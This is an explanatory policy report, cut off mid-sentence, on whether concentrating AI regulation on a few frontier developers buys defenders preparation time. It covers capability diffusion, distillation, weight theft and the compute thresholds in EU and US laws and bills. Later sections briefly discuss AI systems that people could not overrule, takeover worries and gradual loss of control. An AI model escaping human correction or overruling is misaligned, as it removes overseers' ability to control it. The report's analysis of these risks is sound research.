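# Regulating a few frontier AI developers or many actors: does concentrated regulation buy defenders time to prepare?

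## Background: the leading developers, how their capabilities spread, and what the argument claims

A frontier developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. Many AI laws and bills put their heaviest duties on these few companies and require little or nothing of anyone else. Supporters have several reasons, including sparing small firms the cost of compliance and giving defenders time to prepare. If a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws with little human help, appears first at a few companies, rules on those companies might give software maintainers, hospitals and governments a warning, and perhaps some delay, before it reaches people who would misuse it.

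### Why there are so few leading developers

The word "frontier" has two meanings in policy writing, as the policy researchers Toner and Fist pointed out after a series of workshops in 2023. It can mean the models that push past what AI could do before, in which case the group keeps changing. It can also mean every model above a fixed level of risk, a group that only grows because older models stay in it after others catch up. The argument about time relies on the first meaning because it depends on who reaches a new capability earliest.

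By that standard the group is small. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that it includes five to ten American firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of frontier models from eight developers, three of them Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five American developers. Its median estimates for the end of 2025, published in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), show OpenAI first, with access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which had about 0.6 million.

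Money explains much of this. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training. Developers count the arithmetic in operations (FLOP) and call the computing power behind it compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The record cost of a single training run rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

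The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Compute budgets have since grown. OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute for 2026, including the cost of serving its customers, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

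For Chinese firms, chips may be a harder limit than money. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to leaked remarks reported in July 2026 in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Chips are less of a constraint elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five big American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rich newcomer could therefore plausibly find the chips, but it would still need people who know how to use them. Training at this scale is a difficult engineering problem, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion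 of AI Capabilities*, warn that a large stock of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. The leading firms employ many of the researchers who can do the work, and may keep the resulting improvements to themselves.

### Models on a server and models anyone can download

Most people who use a leading model type into a website and never have a copy of the model, which runs on machines that the developer controls. This lets the developer watch for misuse, refuse some requests, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer can also release a model first to a short list of vetted users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

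With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model privately and train it further, which can stop it from refusing harmful requests. Publication also lets outside researchers study the model and businesses run it without sending their data to anyone. But nobody can recall the copies, so Pilz and colleagues describe the release of parameters as irreversible. Chinese developers have tended to release theirs, so a strong Chinese model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, alarms officials in Washington for reasons beyond commercial rivalry.

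### Three ways a capability spreads

Other developers can reproduce a capability later for less money. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An investment of *i* dollars buys H(*i*) operations, where H stands for the price performance of the hardware. Algorithms, A, turn those operations into performance *p*, so that *p* = A(H(*i*)). Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which lets more firms reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, which helps the biggest spenders most (the performance effect). The leaders can therefore stay ahead even as what they did two years ago becomes cheap to reproduce.

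The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance can fall steeply. For image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed result about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a training job that cost just over $1,000 in 2017 should have cost around $6 in 2021, and it actually cost $5. Training costs for language models may not fall at the same rate, but they have fallen too. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of what that model had cost two years before. Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

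Followers may also need less compute because they can skip the experiments that failed for the leaders. If so, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research compute than of the leaders'. Denain and Wu checked this against the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, which is consistent with the prediction. Z.ai's share was 12.3%, which barely supports it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

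The next route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A strong "teacher" model answers thousands of questions or demonstrates thousands of tasks, and a weaker "student" model is trained on the results. Developers openly distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and they can also distill a competitor's. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a small academic case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model.

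The commercial version is much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these firms and its post defends chip export controls, so its account is not neutral. But the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the same charge in a joint advisory in September 2026. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* quotes the advisory's finding that the practice brings "significantly shorter AI development timelines". China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said American firms had distilled Chinese models.

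Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model still needs computing power. But it works on models whose weights never leave the developer's servers, so keeping a model closed does not fully prevent its dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic also points out that the student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards.

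The last route is theft. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without training anything. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, judged that the leading labs were not protected against a state that made them a priority target. An intruder can also steal know-how, such as a training method that nobody outside the company has discovered, which makes rebuilding the model cheaper. RAND has extended its earlier framework for securing weights to cover these "algorithmic insights". The extended framework lists 44 ways to attack them and sets out five levels of protection, each for a more capable adversary.

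None of these routes by itself gives everyone the capability. A spy agency that steals weights will probably keep them, and a rival that distils a model may only sell access to its own. The capability spreads widely once a single developer that has caught up publishes its model.

### What a rule can attach to

Existing law suggests three targets for AI rules: products, companies and uses. Drug regulation applies to the product, so a medicine has to meet the requirements whichever firm makes it. An AI law of this kind would apply to any model above some threshold, usually an amount of training compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, took this approach. Bank regulation applies largely to the company, and a large bank faces requirements that a small one does not, whatever either of them sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan want AI law to follow this pattern,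 which lawyers call entity-based regulation, with annual spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Rules against hiring discrimination apply to a use, whether the employer screens applications by hand or with software. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have extended that approach to AI systems in hiring, lending, insurance and other services, and required the businesses using them to write impact assessments.

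Separately, rules differ in how many people they bind. Concentrated obligations fall only on frontier developers. Broad obligations also fall on smaller developers, companies that host models, businesses that use AI, or operators of systems that attackers might target. A rule triggered by compute or spending is concentrated if legislators set the threshold high enough. Rules on use tend to be broad, sometimes more so than their drafters expected. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the Texas bill as plausibly covering a business that merely advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

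### The argument in six premises

Pilz and colleagues gave an early full statement of the case for concentrating regulation on the leading developers. They concluded that overseeing the largest investors in compute helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that what society can do afterwards depends on how long a harmful capability takes to spread. Two years later, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer. She argued against the hope of keeping dangerous models out of circulation for good, and offered the buffer as a more realistic goal. The argument has the following steps.

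1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at a few developers, because reaching a new level of performance takes more money, chips and skill than matching it later.
2. The law can identify those developers, by compute, spending or some other measure, before the danger is obvious.
3. The law can reach them: they have staff, offices and assets where a regulator's order has force.
4. An interval follows before others catch up. Rules can lengthen it, for instance by requiring better protection of weights, or make it visible, by requiring developers to report what their models can do.
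5. The interval is long enough for useful defence, such as repairing software or stockpiling protective equipment.
6. Defenders will use it.

The argument depends on all six, though most of them can be partly true. For example, a law that binds only American companies still binds many of the leading developers. Four months' notice might give a bank enough time to prepare but be too short to help a vaccine maker.

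Few critics reject every premise. They object least to the claim that dangers appear first at the leading developers, but Toner concedes that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, so that the ability appears everywhere at once. Toner and Fist add that the argument does not apply to algorithmic discrimination, disinformation or job losses, even if every premise is true, because these harms do not mainly come from the most advanced systems.

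There is more disagreement about whether the law can pick out the right companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute can't identify them. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold. They think a company's spending would be a better criterion. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but consider them necessary.

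Other critics deny that the law can reach far enough to lengthen the interval much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights are files, and an American statute does not bind a developer in Hangzhou. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling what companies build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows. According to Toner, many open-source advocates go further and hold that trying to stop the spread would be draconian and would fail anyway.

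Some of the doubts about defence come from people who favour the argument. Toner allows that the buffer may be too short, or that the operators of critical infrastructure may find it extremely hard to overhaul their security in time. Pilz and colleagues expect better models to help defenders in cybersecurity, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even against a defender with the superior model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would aim frontier regulation mainly at the largest companies, acknowledge that such rules may not be adequate once dangerous abilities have spread to models well behind the leaders. They think rules on the leaders would still be necessary then, but write that they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else.

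## What preparation time is, and which risks it can help with

Toner assumes that dangerous abilities will spread beyond the leading developers. She accepts most of the usual argument for locking models down: AI is getting better at coding and science, it could soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, some people would try, and nobody can reliably stop them today. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep such models from spreading at all.

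### A rising cost and a falling one

Toner's reason is that the best model costs more to train every year while any given ability costs less, and a policy can target either the best models or a given ability. A frontier target covers whichever systems are most capable at the time. Regulators who want to know how close companies are to human-level AI, for example, can watch the few firms with the biggest computing clusters, and in five years they will probably still be watching a few firms. A fixed-capability target covers any system that reaches a certain level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. Regulators then have to watch everyone who can afford a model that good, and that group grows each year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

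Helen Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which, every year, a bomb needs less uranium and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first, inspectors could guard the large stockpiles and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In a 2025 interview on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast, she pictured international inspectors turning up at a farmhouse with a couple of acres. Real nuclear controls work fairly well because the technology never improved in this way.

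People who favour restraint describe much the same difficulty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and lists what a halt would require. States would have to move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improved, and restrict some AI research. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model anyway, inspectors would also have to find the small clusters that could run it, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train such a model, and concludes that governments should act soon. Toner draws the opposite lesson about permanent denial, but both agree that restricting AI gets harder over time.

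Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers cannot yet do it. She sees two ways to lengthen it. Governments and companies can delay wide availability, and she values the existing habit of keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. They can also forecast attackers' new abilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people trying to make a biological weapon.

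She thought the buffer for one such ability had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its Deep Research system was close to helping novices create known pathogens. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, interpreted the release of Claude Opus 4 in the same way, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background make bioweapons. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued that other developers would follow because Anthropic had no secret technique.

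The leaders' continuing advantage may also let defenders use better models than attackers have. In cybersecurity, Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the stronger model to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

That lead may not last. When a task has a ceiling, the leader can barely improve once it gets close, and the others catch up. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models in general. It compares a developer whose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year with one that spends $1,000 on each training run. The gap in prediction error between their models widens at first and then shrinks, because extra compute brings diminishing returns while cheaper chips and better algorithms help both. Models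 with similar prediction error might still differ greatly in what they can do, and a leader near the ceiling could still run far more copies. Even so, it is risky to rely on defenders always having the better model.

### The case for keeping dangerous models out of reach

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes a national strategy with three parts: deterrence between great powers, economic and military competitiveness, and nonproliferation. The nonproliferation part concerns terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips to keep them from such people, and developers would guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

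Their case depends on defence being slow. An attacker who releases a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and a cure can take far longer to develop than the pathogen did. Operators of critical infrastructure are slow to install available software fixes. For some threats, there may be no defence. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, for example, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that life normally uses. If a single attack could kill millions of people and repairs take years, a large effort to keep the means of attack scarce is reasonable.

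Toner thinks they want this scarcity to last indefinitely. However, the April 2025 version of the paper describes nonproliferation as a way to gain time for building resilience, not as a permanent solution, which is close to her own position. She is open to all three of their measures as parts of a broader plan. She also reports that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to mean delaying open releases by a year or two and protecting American models from theft.

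The remaining disagreement is about where to put the effort, and it depends mostly on how long defenders need to prepare. If they need much longer than any realistic delay would give them, Hendrycks and his co-authors are right to worry more about access, though the controls they want will get harder to enforce each year. If defenders could be ready in a year or two, most of the effort should go into getting them ready. Toner also thinks the choice of measure depends on the target. Export controls on chips can't stop someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, but they could plausibly limit how many organisations can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

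### Putting dates on it

The argument is easier to test with some notation. Let *F* be the date when defenders have a credible forecast that an ability is coming, and *W* the date when it becomes widely available. Preparation time is

*B* = *W* − *F*

and the gain from a rule is the preparation time it adds:

*G* = *B* (with the rule) − *B* (without it).

Let *R* be the time defenders need, counted from *F*, so a late start makes *R* longer. If *R* is greater than *B*, attackers get the ability first, and people remain exposed for *R* − *B*.

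*F* can differ from the day a company releases a model. Adler mentions a rumour that OpenAI had something like its o1 model for months before the public knew. Such secrecy delays *F*. Good testing, or a clear trend in earlier models, makes it earlier.

Here is an invented example. The first model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and defenders learn about it on the day it is finished. The ability becomes widely available when an equivalent model costs $1 million, because at that price somebody will train one and publish it. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then in years

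*B* = ln(100) / ln(*r*).

With a threefold fall each year, defenders have about 4.2 years. With a tenfold fall they have two.

Both rates have some support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain at about threefold from better algorithms and 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware, or nearly fourfold combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses threefold for algorithms, but adds an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run contribute another threefold, for a total of ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for algorithms, and the estimates Barnett collects range from three- to sixtyfold.

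The disagreement is partly about method. Researchers can fix a level of ability and look for the model that reached it with the least compute, or they can fix the compute and measure how much ability improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the second method and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its own scale, with a median of about 0.4. Relying on any single rate would be a mistake.

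Now suppose a rule delays the publication of the $1 million model by six months, and that defence takes three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | *B* without the delay | *B* with the delay | Period of exposure if *R* is three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4.7 years | None in either case |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 3.4 years | About two months; none with the delay |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | One year; six months with the delay |
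| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years; 1.4 years with the delay |

The delay determines whether defenders are ready in time only if costs fall between about 4.6-fold and 6.3-fold a year. If costs fall more slowly, defenders would be ready even without the delay, and if they fall faster, defenders would still be late, though by six months less. Those six months may still help a lot, because defence is rarely all or nothing, and every hospital that finishes its repairs before *W* is one fewer easy target.

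The effect of a mandatory delay depends largely on which developers it binds. Suppose the law makes only the company with the $100 million model wait before releasing it. *W* may not move, because the developer that later spends $1 million may be able to train its own model without waiting for that release. *W* will move if that developer needs to distil the released model or copy its methods. To push *W* back reliably, a rule has to cover whoever would publish the cheap version first, which may be a firm in another country.

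The gain from early warning, by contrast, does not depend on what the follower does. If the law makes the leading company report a dangerous ability six months sooner than it would have chosen to, *F* moves six months earlier and *G* is six months. A law that covers only frontier developers therefore affects *F* more reliably than *W*, provided that the report reaches the people who have to make the repairs. The size of these effects in practice is an empirical question.

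### What defence takes

The three years in the example were an assumption. The chain of events that Bernardi and colleagues describe helps show what *R* consists of: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Capability-modifying measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing it in stages, act on the first two steps. Societal adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the later steps.

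Adaptation can mean avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or riskier for the user; defence, which stops the use from doing harm; or remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. If terrorists use AI to attack infrastructure, for example, agreements to prosecute them across borders are avoidance, software that detects and repairs flaws is defence, and backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid are remedy. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so a country's benefit from AI will depend on how well it absorbs them, which is a reason to take remedy seriously.

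Societies have adapted in this way before, but slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the example of cars. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking also took decades after people understood the harm. In both cases, persuading people to act took up much of *R*.

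Cyber defence mostly means changing existing software. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the defender. Once someone has written a fix, copying it takes almost no effort, but installing it is slow. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Toner contrasted a teenager in a basement, who could use a new model almost immediately, with America's critical infrastructure providers, who have to go through very old code and update their office systems and industrial machinery separately.

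The interviewer had heard that language models were greatly speeding up formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Toner replied that there would probably be a dangerous transition even if AI favours defenders in the end. In her view, water treatment plant staff need a finished tool they can use without knowing much about AI, more than they need access to the most advanced model. For cyber defence, then, *R* is mainly the time thousands of organisations take to install such tools.

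Biological defence involves more physical goods and more unsolved research. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, and building factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production. A government could start on all of these without knowing which pathogen to expect. She also suggests developing a universal flu vaccine and antivirals that work against many viruses, but these are research problems, and funding them does not guarantee a solution by a given date.

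A vaccine against a particular engineered pathogen is even harder to prepare in advance, because nobody can start on it until they know what the pathogen is. Defenders can use preparation time to build the factory, but people may have to rely on masks, tests and isolation while scientists develop the vaccine. Some useful work involves neither biology nor AI, such as improving the FBI's ability to detect plots.

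Cyber defenders can therefore get more from a short interval, at least for systems whose owners act quickly. In biology, a short interval is enough for stockpiles and screening but probably not for new drugs. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers her lists as a sketch. Neither she nor Bernardi and his co-authors estimate how long any of these measures would take. This weakens the argument, because *B* means little without *R* to compare it with.

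### Hard cases

If a new technique suddenly improves models already in circulation, as Toner concedes it might, *W* arrives without warning and *B* is close to zero. Developers keep finding improvements that they can apply after training, and a model may also do better if it runs for longer on each problem. Barnett notes that running a model for longer might still need a large cluster, which would limit who could do it.

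*B* can even be negative. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss a dangerous ability in testing, and that people may discover it only after the model is widely available. A rule about new models cannot help with copies that people already have. Retesting popular open-weight models whenever a new technique appears might at least make *F* earlier.

A related problem is that some specialised models take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. They think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. There may never be a time when only a few large companies can afford to train such a tool, in which case watching those companies would give no warning.

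A harm with no known defence creates the opposite difficulty. *B* might be long, but *R* has no known end, so a government cannot say how much time would be enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors have their strongest case here, because postponing the danger may be the best option even if nobody can postpone it forever. Pilz and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to adaptation, say that governments may need to restrict such capabilities, perhaps with moratoria on particular kinds of research, and should prepare the means in advance. Adaptation can still help. Suppliers can refuse to sell a pathogen's DNA even if there is no cure for it, and extra years might allow researchers to find a defence.

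Several abilities might also arrive together. If two defences would each take two years and need the same engineers, doing both could take four years. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats, economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil all come within a few years. How likely that is depends on how fast AI improves, and using AI to do AI research could speed this up a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether such progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, and finds that it does in 49% of simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty is how fast AI becomes more efficient, which also determines *B* in the example above. If progress did accelerate this way, the cost of many abilities would fall quickly at the same time, while infrastructure operators would still be installing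 updates at their usual pace.

Toner entirely excludes the risk that people lose control of an AI system more capable than they are. The adaptation buffer is the time between the first model with an ability and the copies that reach malicious users. If the first model is the danger, the harm can happen before anything spreads, and a later *W* does not help. This risk comes from the most advanced systems, so it calls for regulation that targets the frontier. Toner told 80,000 Hours that worries about a takeover do not arise if AI remains a tool that people use for their own ends, but that she did not yet know whether it would.

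Bernardi and colleagues apply adaptation to a gradual kind of loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to decide better. A society could respond by limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human approval, and removing AI systems from positions where they do harm. These measures work only if people can still overrule the AI systems.

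Pilz and colleagues consider a case where the leading developer recognises the danger of a system that people could not overrule and decides not to deploy it. As costs fall, others could still build such a system later. The leading developers could agree to pause, but the pause would work only while few others could build one, and the time would be useful only if researchers could learn how to control such a system before someone else built it.

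## Where the law draws the line: compute, money or capability

Concentrated regulation depends on legislators identifying which developers will reach a dangerous capability first, before anyone has seen that capability. They therefore need something they can measure in advance. Most have chosen training compute, and many have added a revenue or spending test to spare small firms the heaviest duties. Critics of compute thresholds would rather use money alone or a model's capabilities.

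### The thresholds in force and in Congress

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act puts extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025.

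American legislators set the compute threshold ten times higher. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and an amendment added the requirement that this compute cost at least $100 million. California's later law, SB 53, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the cost test. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

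New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws apply the revenue test only to large developers. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Tam's *United States* reports that SB 53 took effect in January 2026, that RAISE follows in January 2027, and that an Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028.

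The most detailed federal scheme is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It has three tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

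The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan sets out what each tier would have to do. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. A licensed outside body would continuously assess the very large developers.

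Trahan has since revised the bill. On November 19 she released a new summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figures here are therefore from the July bill. The sponsors' June draft had defined a large developer by revenue above $500 million, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill instead combined a much lower revenue figure with a spending test.

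| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Basic trigger | Trigger for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None above this |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million in compute | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
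| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Before House committees; under revision | Over 10²⁶ operations | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before a House committee | Over $100 million in training compute, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | None |

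The last bill in the table would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's two tests. The second depends on what a system earned last year. A system that went on sale this month earned nothing then, so the bill would seem to miss new models when they are most likely to have new abilities.

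Two other federal proposals would impose stricter requirements on developers but are less clear about which developers they cover. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use or release. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the bill's targets as "frontier labs" and gives no number.

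Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill. It builds on a framework that would apply to developers who train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic would be well above those thresholds.

### Why legislators chose training compute

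A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts. For an ordinary language model, engineers use the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of one), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, released in December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one.

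Knowing early that a law covers a model matters a great deal for preparation time, because a law that applies as soon as a company starts training can require tests and plans before the model exists. California seems to have had this in mind. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, including whether developers could find out earlier and more simply that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could check. A training compute threshold lets developers find out early, but it is harder for outsiders to check because leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

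A model's cost also rises with the compute used to train it, so a high compute threshold exempts small firms without the law having to define them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after the SB 1047 veto, defends thresholds mainly on this ground. It argues that if regulators measured danger directly instead, they would have to order expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that plainly posed no danger. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release.

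The article proposes first testing all models above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, then restricting only those that fail. If one generation of models proves safe, regulators would raise the threshold before the next. Compute doesn't have to measure risk accurately under this scheme, because it only determines which models are tested.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research has shown models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047's supporters chose that threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

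### How compute and ability come apart

Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit lab, made the most thorough early criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion parameters. By the formula above, the Llama model took about a fifth as much training compute. Hooker suggested keeping thresholds but adjusting them as the field changes, and adding an index that combines several measures of risk.

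A bigger problem arose in September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, when OpenAI introduced o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. Some of such a model's ability depends on the computing power it uses to answer each question, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. Counting the computing power that users consume doesn't help much either, since a harmless but popular chatbot would soon cross any threshold.

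Some laws assume that AI progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, the main training runs in which models learn to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo (2025) argued that if returns are falling, more developers can reach the level that pretraining achieves, and they will compete by adding abilities in other ways. Regulators would then have more companies to watch and a worse measure for choosing among them. Caputo proposed requiring more transparency and looking for new bottlenecks that regulators could use.

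Pretraining still matters, as the fivefold yearly growth in the largest runs described earlier shows. The objection holds anyway, because a developer can now gain a lot of ability with compute that the threshold misses.

Efficiency creates a different difficulty. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took just over 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for it threefold a year. Other developers can soon build an equivalent below the American threshold. They can build one below the European threshold after

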